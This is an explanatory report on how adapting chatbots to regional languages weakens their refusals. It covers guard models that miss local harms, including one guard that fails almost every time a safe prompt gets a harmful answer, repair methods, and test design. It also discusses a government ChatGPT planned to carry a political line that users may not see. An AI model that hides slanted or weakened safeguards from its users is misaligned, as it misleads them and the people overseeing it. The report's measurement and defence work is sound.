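Three native Korean speakers from outside the team also found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning. The first read answers to 225 prompts and marked 11 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 28 after. Weighted to represent all 291 prompts, the rise was 6.0 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the guard. The other two read answers to 150 of the same prompts and found rises of 10.4 and 9.6 points. These comparisons use a single seed. The guard's average rise across three seeds was slightly lower, at 12.7 points.

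The author and the first outside reader gave the same mark to 370 of the 378 answers they both read. They probably reached different conclusions because they read different numbers and selections of prompts. The outside reader's set included all 53 prompts on which the guard's verdict changed, and these accounted for 16 of the 17 extra unsafe answers the reader found. Only one came from the other 172 prompts, so the guard's verdicts missed little of the change that the reader could see.

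The human readers agreed much less about a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 3 billion parameters. The share of Korean answers that the guard marked unsafe rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. The author marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after, and the first outside reader found no significant rise on half of those prompts. The other two readers each checked 50 of the prompts and found clear rises in unsafe answers, from 9 to 20 and from 7 to 15. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the rise on Granite likely but not established. The author was much stricter than the others on this model, which shows the danger of relying on one reader.

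### Subtracting the guard's false alarms

The flags on harmless prompts offer another way to estimate the guard's error. If the guard reacted only to harm, fine-tuning should hardly change how often it flags answers to harmless questions. In Korean, that rate doubled from 5.6% to 11.1%. Treating the whole increase as false alarms and subtracting it from the rise on harmful prompts gives

$$(17.9 - 5.2) - (11.1 - 5.6) = 12.7 - 5.5 = 7.2 \text{ points}$$

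The 95% interval for the corrected rise runs from 2.0 to 12.4 points, so a rise remains. Across the 291 prompts, the estimate falls from about 37 extra harmful answers to about 21. The corrected rise is 57% of the original, within the range the outside readers found.

That agreement is partly luck. The same subtraction gives −2.8 points in English and −3.1 in Chinese, which would mean fine-tuning made the model safer in both languages, even though the model refused fewer harmful requests. The method assumes that the guard's false alarms increase equally on harmful and harmless prompts, which is doubtful. The XSTest prompts are meant to look dangerous, and a model that refuses less will answer more of them. Nobody has read the flagged answers, and if some really are harmful, the subtraction removes too much. It could also remove too little, because a harmful prompt can make the guard more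 likely to flag a safe answer. The calculation is useful as a warning that the guard's figure may be too high, but it can't replace a native speaker's review of the answers.

### Two repairs and their side effects

Nikkumbh and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent the loss of refusals, both using 47 of the starting model's refusals in English, Korean and Chinese. One method, SafeGrad, compares each training update with the update that would preserve those refusals and removes the part that conflicts with it. The other mixes one or five copies of the refusals into the training data.

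The table averages results over the two seeds that the team used to compare the repairs. The over-refusal figures come from the harmless XSTest prompts.

| Version | Flagged, Korean | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
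| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% |

Five copies brought the Korean flagged rate almost back to its original level, but the model then refused about one in seven harmless English prompts. SafeGrad restored less of the lost safety but kept over-refusal close to the starting model's level. A public health service might prefer SafeGrad because its users often ask innocent questions about drugs or self-harm.

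The 47 refusals were responses to prompts from MultiJail, which also supplied the main test's prompts, though the team kept those 47 prompts out of the test. Both repairs also worked on the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so they didn't merely teach the model to recognise MultiJail. But no person has read the repaired models' answers. Mixing in refusals trains the model to use explicit refusal phrases, and the guard may respond to those phrases as well as to any reduction in harm.

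### Guards know less about local harms

A guard's list of supported languages is weak evidence of its accuracy. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that their training data relies heavily on machine translations of English examples. Accuracy can fall sharply outside English. In a test reported in *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025), OpenAI's moderation service caught 60% of unsafe prompts in English but 29% in a multilingual set of mostly Southeast Asian languages, while LlamaGuard caught 59% and 50%.

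*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison for the region, covering 20 models and four commercial services in seven Southeast Asian languages and English. The benchmark has three parts. The first consists of general English examples that were machine-translated and then corrected by people. For the second, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local subjects such as festivals and public figures. The third consists of requests for content that encourages or explains things people should not do in each country, such as breaking a taboo.

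The scores below measure how well a guard ranks harmful prompts above safe ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect guard scores 100, and one that guesses scores roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful. Each cell gives the English score, then the average for the regional languages.

| Judge | General prompts | Local subjects | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94 / 91 | 96 / 95 | 55 / 46 |
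| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 94 / 90 | 97 / 96 | 57 / 47 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88 / 78 | 95 / 86 | 46 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 95 / 92 | 99 / 98 | 65 / 60 |

Across all the judges, performance fell by an average of between 5 and 6 points when the language changed from English to the regional languages. It fell by about 36 points when the prompts changed from general topics to local taboos, even when they were in English. So translating the answers into English for a stronger judge, as some testers do, wouldn't solve most of the problem, because the judge also has to recognise that the behaviour is offensive or illegal in that country.

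Part of the 36-point drop probably comes from the scoring. Many of the taboo prompts were "sensitive", meaning annotators couldn't agree whether they were harmful, and the main results count sensitive prompts as safe. That leaves fewer harmful prompts to find, so even a guard that guesses scores lower. The drop was only about 21 points for answers, where sensitive cases count as harmful.

The disagreements between annotators also limit what any safety score can show. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. Guard models tended to label such sensitive cases as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A ministry has to decide how its chatbot should handle these cases before anyone can test whether it does.

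LlamaGuard 3 misclassified more than 99% of pairs in which a safe prompt received a harmful answer, often labelling both the prompt and the answer safe. A regional chatbot that gives dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question could therefore pass a test that uses this guard.

### Guards built for a region

Local training data helps a model judge safety. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a judge model trained on Southeast Asian text scored 7.3 points higher on taboo prompts in the regional languages when instructed to consider the country's norms. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, presumably because they lacked the knowledge of those norms needed to apply them.

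The same research group then built a regional guard, which Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) describe in *SEA-Guard*. Language models took on personas from each country and wrote prompts and answers about local subjects. Another model labelled every example ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the average decided the final label, with a threshold of 0.66 for "harmful". The finished set has about 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked a sample and found that 8% were both poorly written and poorly labelled.

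On taboo prompts in the regional languages, the 12-billion-parameter SEA-Guard scored 61.7, well above the 49.0 scored by the Qwen3Guard model from the Korean experiment. But ShieldGemma, a general guard with 27 billion parameters, scored 59.4 without special regional training. SEA-Guard had a clearer advantage over ShieldGemma in judging answers, at 73.2 to 58.2. The same group made both SEA-Guard and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

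Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a similar guard for ten Indian languages, largely on machine-translated data. They report that it flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Their percentages fit a test with 449 unsafe prompts and one safe one, whereas XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe. The percentages also imply that the guard flagged 263 of the 450 prompts. If these were the standard prompts, it flagged at least 63 of the 250 safe ones, an over-refusal rate of at least 25%. A region should try a guard on some of its own prompts before adopting it on the basis of a published score.

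### The minimum for a before-and-after test

A convincing test has to compare the finished regional model with the exact model it came from, using the same prompts, system instructions and limit on answer length. The limit matters because models may differ in how much they write. In the Korean experiment, it cut off 34% of the starting model's answers but only 8% of the fine-tuned model's. Nikkumbh and colleagues regenerated the cut-off answers in full and got nearly the same rise, 13.2 points.

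A test with too few prompts can also miss a decline in safety. Suppose that, of all the harmful prompts in a test, the adapted model answers 8% that the original refused and refuses 3% that the original answered, a net rise of 5 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 6.4 points, so the test could easily miss the rise. With 400 prompts, the margin is about 3.2 points, small enough to detect it. Testers need about 400 prompts in each language, and more if they want separate results for each kind of harm.

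The rest of the minimum follows from the errors above:

- Test every language the model will serve, including English and any that were absent from the training data.
- Have native speakers correct the translated prompts and write new ones about local harms.
- Include harmless prompts that look dangerous, both to measure over-refusal and to see whether the judge's false alarms have increased.
- Give incoherent answers their own label.
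- Check the judge against people in each language before relying on its figures.
- Ask at least two native speakers from outside the team to read answers from both models without knowing which is which. They should read all the cases where the judge's verdict changed and a random sample of the rest.

A developer who wants to claim that a training method is safe also needs several training runs with different random seeds. A ministry that has chosen a finished model needs to test only that model, but it has to test again after any further training.

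None of this needs a large budget, and a government that can afford to adapt a chatbot for its citizens can also afford to have a few of them read its answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues did most of their work on a laptop and spent $39.60 on cloud computing. Their first outside reader read 640 entries in less than two hours. Finding suitable readers could be much harder for a smaller language, though, and writing good local prompts takes longer than reading answers.

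## Which methods preserve or restore the safeguards?

Several methods can prevent most of the loss of refusals, and developers in a region can use nearly all of them once they have downloaded a model's weights. In one English experiment, mixing in a few hundred safety examples during fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 66% to under 1%. There is much less evidence for new languages. ElChat, a repair method designed for language adaptation, has no published test of its effect on refusals.

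### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

A developer can first protect a model when choosing the training data. The developer can select examples by the length of their gradients. An example's gradient lists how strongly training on it would push each weight, and in which direction. Examples with longer gradients change the weights more. In a model with two weights, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ has length 5.

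In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training examples with the largest gradients weaken the safeguards most. They fine-tuned two chatbots on different selections of 3,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, then gave each version 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer.

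| Examples chosen for training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Longest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, as classification questions do. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. A chatbot that usually writes in paragraphs gives a one-word answer a very low probability, so training on it causes a large correction. This fits Qi and colleagues' suggestion that unfamiliar openings cause the early damage. But Cao and colleagues found that training on medical exam questions, which can also have very short answers, barely affected refusals, so answer length may not be the whole explanation.

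The full method makes its selection batch by batch during training. It discards examples whose loss is unusually high or low, calculates gradients for the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch closest to the median. Bach and colleagues used it while fine-tuning three models on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. The unsafe rates below are averages over all four stages, and the task scores are averages over the last three:

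| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary training | Unsafe answers, selected examples | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 10.2% | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 18.3% | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 6.0% | 54.2 | 58.1 |

The method barely lowered task performance, but it increased computation by 51%. Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients instead made the models even safer, with unsafe rates of 3.0% to 13.3%, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Some of the benefit may come from training on less data, since choosing examples at random also lowered the unsafe rates, to between 11.8% and 31.9%.

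All this training was in English. In a mixture of English and Hausa, a model's gradients would probably be largest on the text it predicts poorly, which would often be the Hausa. The filter could then protect refusals by discarding the examples most useful for the regional project. Selecting examples separately within each language might avoid this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### Replaying refusals during training

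Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat refusing harmful requests as the first task and the customer's fine-tuning as the second. They safety-trained the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, film-review sentiment, or Python code.

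They compared six continual-learning methods, which protect the first task in different ways:

- Dark experience replay (DER) stores some harmful prompts, along with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. It then penalises the model for moving away from those scores.
- Refresh learning also replays safety examples, but adds a small unlearning step before each update.
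- A-GEM removes the part of each update that conflicts with the stored refusals, much as SafeGrad does.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety data. It keeps the model's internal activations on the new training examples close to those of the safety-trained model.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters for safety and penalises changes to the important ones.
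- MagMax merges the models after training, keeping the larger of the two changes to each weight.

The loss for DER is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where $z$ holds the stored scores for a harmful prompt $x$, $f_\theta(x)$ holds the current scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the safety-trained model gave "Sorry" a score of 6 and "Sure" a score of 1. If fine-tuning moves these to 4 and 3, the penalty is $\lambda(2^2 + 2^2) = 8\lambda$. Storing the scores preserves more than the refusal itself, because they also record how close the model came to saying something else.

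Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, then the score on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
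| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

DER and A-GEM nearly eliminated unsafe answers and lowered scores on the new tasks by at most 2.8 points. With EWC, the model lost more than half of its coding score in one case and most of its safety training in another.

Alssum and colleagues prefer DER because it also worked best when the customer's data contained harmful examples. When these made up 10% of the mathematics data, DER's unsafe rate was 2.3%, compared with 16.6% for A-GEM. At 20%, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. With 10% harmful data, cutting the stored safety examples for the mathematics task from 250 to 50 raised DER's rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

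In the same setting, however, models trained with DER refused between 9% and 16% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while those trained with LwF refused at most 3%. A region that has checked its own data might therefore prefer LwF. The LwF results need confirming, though, because the paper gives the same three unsafe rates for clean data and for 10% harmful data, which may be a copying error.

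These results probably overstate how much replay would help a released chatbot. Ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the unsafe rate to 66% here, but only to 3.3% when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's chat version of Llama 2. The home-made safety training was evidently much more fragile than Meta's, so there was more damage to prevent. The replayed examples also came from the same collection as the original safety training. Developers adapting a model like Llama can't replay such examples, because Meta hasn't published its safety data.

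Developers in a region can work around this by giving the downloaded chatbot a public set of harmful prompts and saving its refusals, along with the scores if they want to use DER. Nikkumbh and colleagues did a simple version of this in three languages with only 47 refusals. *GR-SAP* (2026) also proposes replaying generated examples to preserve safety. But a starting model that rarely refuses in a given language will produce few good refusals to save.

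### Adding back the original post-training

Some methods let the language training go ahead and repair the model afterwards. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, do this with subtraction and addition. They adapt the pretrained model to the new language, then add the difference between the original developer's chat and pretrained models:

$$\theta_{\text{adapted chat}} = \theta_{\text{adapted pretrained}} + (\theta_{\text{original chat}} - \theta_{\text{original pretrained}})$$

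Each $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model, and the part in brackets is the chat vector. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model and 0.58 in the chat model, so post-training raised it by 0.08. If training on local text moves the pretrained weight to 0.47, the new chat model gets $0.47 + 0.08 = 0.55$. The calculation requires no training or example conversations, but it assumes that the effects of the two changes can be added.

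Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They also fine-tuned some versions on about 80,000 Chinese instructions. They gave each version 200 prompts in each of seven risk categories and used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses. The last column shows the average unsafe rate across the seven categories.

| Version | Insults | Crime | Average |
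|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, adapted and fine-tuned | 66.0% | 37.5% | 21.4% |
| Finished chatbot, adapted and fine-tuned | 13.0% | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| Pretrained model, adapted, plus chat vector | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| Pretrained model, adapted and fine-tuned, plus chat vector | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

The chat vector carried much of Meta's safety training into Chinese, and it worked slightly better than adapting the finished chatbot directly. However, it also brought back some replies in English. The version in the third row replied in Chinese to only 62.6% of the safety prompts, and a similar version of another Chinese model did so for only 20.9%. The test counts a refusal in English as safe, even though it isn't much use to someone who can't read English.

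Adding the vector at half strength can fix the language problem, but its effects on safety are mixed. In that other Chinese model, it raised the share of answers in Chinese to 99.9%, but the unsafe rate for insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the vector was added at half strength after Chinese fine-tuning, the model answered entirely in Chinese and its unsafe rate for insults was only 1.5%. The strength therefore needs testing for each model. The models are old, and no people checked the judge's labels.

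### ElChat works without the pretrained model

A region can't calculate a chat vector if the developer has published only the chatbot, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed ElChat for this case. It adapts the chatbot directly and then restores parts of the original:

1. The developer expands the vocabulary by training a tokeniser on local text and adding its 10,000 most frequent new tokens. Each new token starts with the average weights of the old tokens that previously spelled it.
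2. The model trains on 500 million tokens of raw local text, without the chat template. Only the token tables, the two lowest layers and the two highest layers can change.
3. The developer merges the trained layers with the same layers of the original chatbot. The outermost layers take 30% from the original and 70% from the adapted model, and the next ones take half from each.
4. The developer copies back the original weights of the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

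With vocabulary expansion, the adapted models generated text about two to six times as fast as the originals across languages and tasks. Qwen2.5 needs 3.48 times as many steps to process Amharic with its original vocabulary as with the expanded one.

The team tested seven languages (Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu) on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three of them on Qwen3 14B. The table averages the results for the two smaller models over all seven languages. An "unrepaired" chatbot went through only the first two steps. The first three tests are in the new languages, and IFEval is in English. Higher scores are better on every test.

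| Model and version | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | ImplicitHate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, unrepaired | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, chat vector | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5, ElChat | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, original | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1, unrepaired | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
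| Llama 3.1, chat vector | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1, ElChat | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

ElChat followed English instructions better than the chat vector did, but much worse than the original chatbots. On the safety tests, it did better than the chat vector at truthfulness in Llama but worse on both hate-speech tests in both models. These results are averages, and scores varied widely between languages. With ElChat, Llama's truthfulness score rose from 0.40 to 0.65 in Telugu but fell from 0.46 to 0.15 in Gujarati.

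None of these tests measures refusals. TruthfulQA checks whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. The two hate-speech tests compare how likely the model is to produce harmless and hateful sentences, and a score of 0.09 means the hateful one is usually more likely. Training on raw local text roughly doubled these scores, while merging the original chatbot back in lowered them. If the scores tracked refusals, the original chatbots would be the least safe versions in the table, which seems unlikely.

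ElChat may also preserve refusals. Cao and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusing fades at the end of the chat template, and ElChat restores the tokens that make up the template. Without the restored tokens, Llama's IFEval score fell from 0.47 to 0.39 and its school mathematics score from 0.58 to 0.37. Testing the adapted models on a few hundred harmful requests in Telugu would show whether refusals benefit as well.

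The results for Qwen3 14B suggest that some newer models may not need this adaptation. It improved the model's Amharic but lowered some scores in Bengali and Telugu, by up to 18 points on a test of Bengali knowledge. Qwen3 officially supports both languages, so it probably knew them well already.

### Borrowing English safety examples

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tested models on harmful requests in new languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They tried to preserve the models' refusals by mixing 2,000 English safety examples into the training data.

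They also tried training a separate copy on the English safety examples and merging it with the local-language copy. The program measures how much each layer changed in each copy, relative to the layer's original size and to the changes in that copy's other layers. It then uses the layer from the copy with the larger relative change, or averages the two versions when the changes are nearly equal.

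The table shows the percentage of MultiJail answers that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe.

| Model and language | Starting model | Local instructions only | English safety data mixed in | Merged by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 35.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama, Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 22.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama, Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama, Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 33.3 | 24.5 |
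| Qwen3, Korean | 11.0 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3, Bengali | 17.0 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 27.2 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3, Telugu | 33.5 | 41.2 | 38.7 | 33.7 |

English safety data helped a lot in Korean but didn't help Qwen3 at all in Swahili. Merging usually worked better than mixing, but mixing did better for Llama in Bengali and Swahili. The Swahili figures are the least reliable, because the judge agreed with human labels on only 35 of 50 sampled answers, compared with all 50 in Korean.

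The experiment is weaker evidence on whether merging preserves new language skills, since the models gained few. Llama's average reading comprehension rose only from 55.1% to 56.3% after the local training, and its mathematics score fell. (The paper gives the first figure as 50.1%, but its results for the four languages average 55.1%.) Training Llama on the English safety data alone gave an average unsafe rate of 16.0%, lower than the 18.7% from merging. Shin and Hwang didn't test over-refusal either, so some of the improvement may come from models refusing harmless requests.

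RESTA, a method from 2024, also repairs a model by adding a vector. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), the developer makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the aligned model, then adds the difference between the two to the fine-tuned model. The drawbacks are the need to create an unsafe copy and the result's dependence on which harms that copy's training data covered. *BYOL* (2026), a project on adding languages to existing models, found that merging helped preserve the behaviour on bias and toxicity that the model had learned in English. It cautions that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in many languages, and suggests building guard models for particular languages or small language families.

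### New safety training in the regional language

If the starting model never refused reliably, the developer has to teach it to refuse. Azmi and colleagues did this for Sailor2 with about 2,000 Indonesian examples.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* compared two ways of safety-training Qwen2.5 7B in Hausa. Supervised fine-tuning made refusals more fluent and better targeted. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO) improved the targeting further but made the model's Hausa much worse with every dataset tested. No version was best at all three of safety, helpfulness and fluency. Developers who use DPO to adapt a model to a region should therefore have native speakers read ordinary answers as well as refusals.

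Safety examples are hard to get in many languages. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that most safety methods were designed for English and rely on large labelled datasets that most languages don't have. A mistranslated prompt can also train the model to refuse something harmless. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 Hindi study in which data quality mattered more than quantity. In the Hausa experiment, however, supervised fine-tuning worked better with a larger, noisier dataset, so the best balance between the two may depend on how well the model already handles the language.

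### What a region needs for each method

All the methods in the table need the chatbot's weights. The middle column lists what else a region would need, apart from its own training data.

| Method | Also needed | Tested in a new language? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting examples by gradient | Nothing | No, English tasks only |
| LwF | Nothing | No, English tasks only |
| DER, A-GEM | Harmful prompts with refusals | No, English tasks only |
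| Mixing in refusals, SafeGrad | Harmful prompts with refusals | Yes, with harmful requests |
| Source-Shielded Updates | A few hundred English conversations | Yes, but safety only in English |
| Chat vector | The original pretrained model | Yes, with unsafe prompts in Chinese |
| ElChat | Nothing | Yes, but not for refusals |
| Layer merging | English safety examples | Yes, with harmful requests in four languages |
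| New safety training | Safety examples in the regional language or a related one | Yes, with harmful prompts in Indonesian and Hausa |

A region that has downloaded the weights can use every method here, though the chat vector also requires the pretrained model, which the developer may not have published. If the developer has kept its original safety data private, only the developer can replay it.

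A region that adapts a model through a company's fine-tuning service has far fewer options, because it can usually change only the examples it sends. It could add refusals, for instance, but the company's checks might reject them because they contain harmful requests. The company controls the training and holds all the weights, so it could use any of these methods for the region. Alssum and colleagues designed their experiments for this arrangement, in which the customer supplies the data and the company protects the model's refusals.

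## What may a regional version change, and who is responsible for its safeguards?

A government that commissions its own chatbot may want it to refuse different requests than the starting model does. The repair methods try to restore every original refusal, which could undo some of the changes the government asked for. The developer therefore needs a written list of the requested changes before training begins. Any other change in the model's refusals is an accident for the developer to repair.

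OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug if training accidentally teaches a model to break the Spec. It may fix the bug by changing either the model or the Spec, so a customer should keep a dated copy of the Spec. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible. A region could translate these scenarios and run them on both its version and the starting model.

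A government might ask for a new restriction, which makes the model refuse more, or for a political line, which makes it answer differently. It might also ask the developer to lift a safeguard. The compliance rate would show a lifted safeguard but could easily miss a political line, because a politically slanted answer isn't necessarily a response to a harmful request. To detect a political line, testers have to ask both versions the same political questions and compare the facts in the answers.

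Requested changes can also have unintended effects. When Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed saved refusals into their training data, the model began to refuse more harmless English prompts. A model trained to avoid the subject of gay rights might also stop explaining how to prevent HIV. A restriction in a filter or the system instructions is easier to inspect and remove, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

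### The ChatGPT planned for the Emirati government

Albergotti's sources said the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and G42 were discussing in February 2026 would reflect the UAE's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its dialect. OpenAI officials told him it was for the government's own use. OpenAI chose fine-tuning because retraining would have cost too much.

One person who had worked on the project, speaking anonymously, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still under discussion at the time, and this single account of what the UAE wanted doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

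But OpenAI had financial reasons to be accommodating. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion. The UAE was also the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as "rooted in democratic values".

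OpenAI planned to keep offering the separate, public version of ChatGPT in the UAE and to adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content, with a notice to the user. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request breaks local law.

In a blog post quoting Albergotti's article, Issandr Amrani asked why the UAE wasn't relying on its own models, even if they were less advanced. The Emirati developers of Jais can set its content rules without asking a foreign company, whereas the government has to negotiate the rules for ChatGPT, which is a stronger model.

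Nine months later, Abu Dhabi and OpenAI announced other joint work but did not announce this chatbot. Altman and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi attended the signing of four agreements on 2 November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which relied on the state news agency. One is a five-year deal with Inception42, the G42 subsidiary that works on Jais, to expand the use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education.

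Another deal launched a project to put government policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Each assessment cites the rule it is based on, and officials make the final decision. The models run on chips in data centres inside the UAE. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that this part of the work so far consists of one pilot, on food imports. Supplying rules as text need not involve fine-tuning.

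*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior official who said the partnership began early in 2026, about when Albergotti's article appeared. The November announcement mentions neither a fine-tuned ChatGPT nor a political line, so the original plan may have gone ahead quietly, changed or lapsed. No evaluation of such a version appears to be public.

### Which of OpenAI's promises cover a government?

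OpenAI published its localisation policy on 6 February 2026, the same day as Albergotti's article. Some of the policy's commitments apply wherever OpenAI's models run, while others apply only when the company offers a product directly to consumers.

| Commitment | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| No enabling of severe harms, such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Every deployment |
| No use for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes | Every deployment |
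| Privacy in conversations with the model | Every deployment |
| Easy access to reliable safety-critical information | OpenAI's consumer products |
| Localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts | OpenAI's consumer products |
| Each response discloses what kind of information the law has removed and why, and identifies anything added | OpenAI's consumer products |

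The Emirati government version probably falls outside the last three. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages, but doesn't require, developers who build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer principles. OpenAI justifies this by saying that anyone can still use the consumer version, but that may not help a civil servant whose employer provides only the government version.

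The Estonian student pilot may fall outside them too. OpenAI is running it as part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions, and has adapted it to Estonia's curriculum and teaching methods. Nothing suggests that Estonia wants it to promote a political line. But if ChatGPT Edu counts as an organisation's account, the students have no firm promise that localisation won't change the balance of facts, unless OpenAI has made one in its contract.

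The Model Spec also gives its rules different levels of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest-level rules, which cover areas such as catastrophic risks and physical harm. Objectivity is a default, so a developer or user can override it with an explicit instruction. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But an agency building a chatbot on the same model could perhaps instruct it to take the government's side, and users may not see such instructions.

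OpenAI's usage policies and the commitments for every deployment would still apply. Whether they rule out a political line depends largely on what counts as manipulation, which the localisation policy doesn't define. Training a chatbot to persuade voters that an opposition party is criminal would surely count, but it's harder to say whether training one to describe the monarchy warmly and leave out its critics would. The second case seems closer to what Albergotti's source described.

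Even the consumer promises don't fully cover local law. The October 2025 *Model Spec* bars localisation from overriding the binding principles, except to comply with the law. The February policy explains how OpenAI would disclose information that a law requires it to remove or add, but not what the company would do if a law required a particular account of a disputed event.

Some changes are also easier to disclose than others. A filter that blocks an answer can attach a notice, because blocking is a separate step that can trigger one. If fine-tuning has changed how a model describes an election, there is no such step. OpenAI could keep its promise about omissions most reliably by putting legal restrictions in filters and system instructions rather than in the training data.

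### The arguments over local rules

OpenAI argues that a useful model has to respect local laws and reflect local norms, and that governments want systems they help build as well as translations. OpenAI sells such systems, but independent work by Azmi and colleagues supports its argument. They found that models mishandled Indonesian subjects that a foreign developer could easily overlook.

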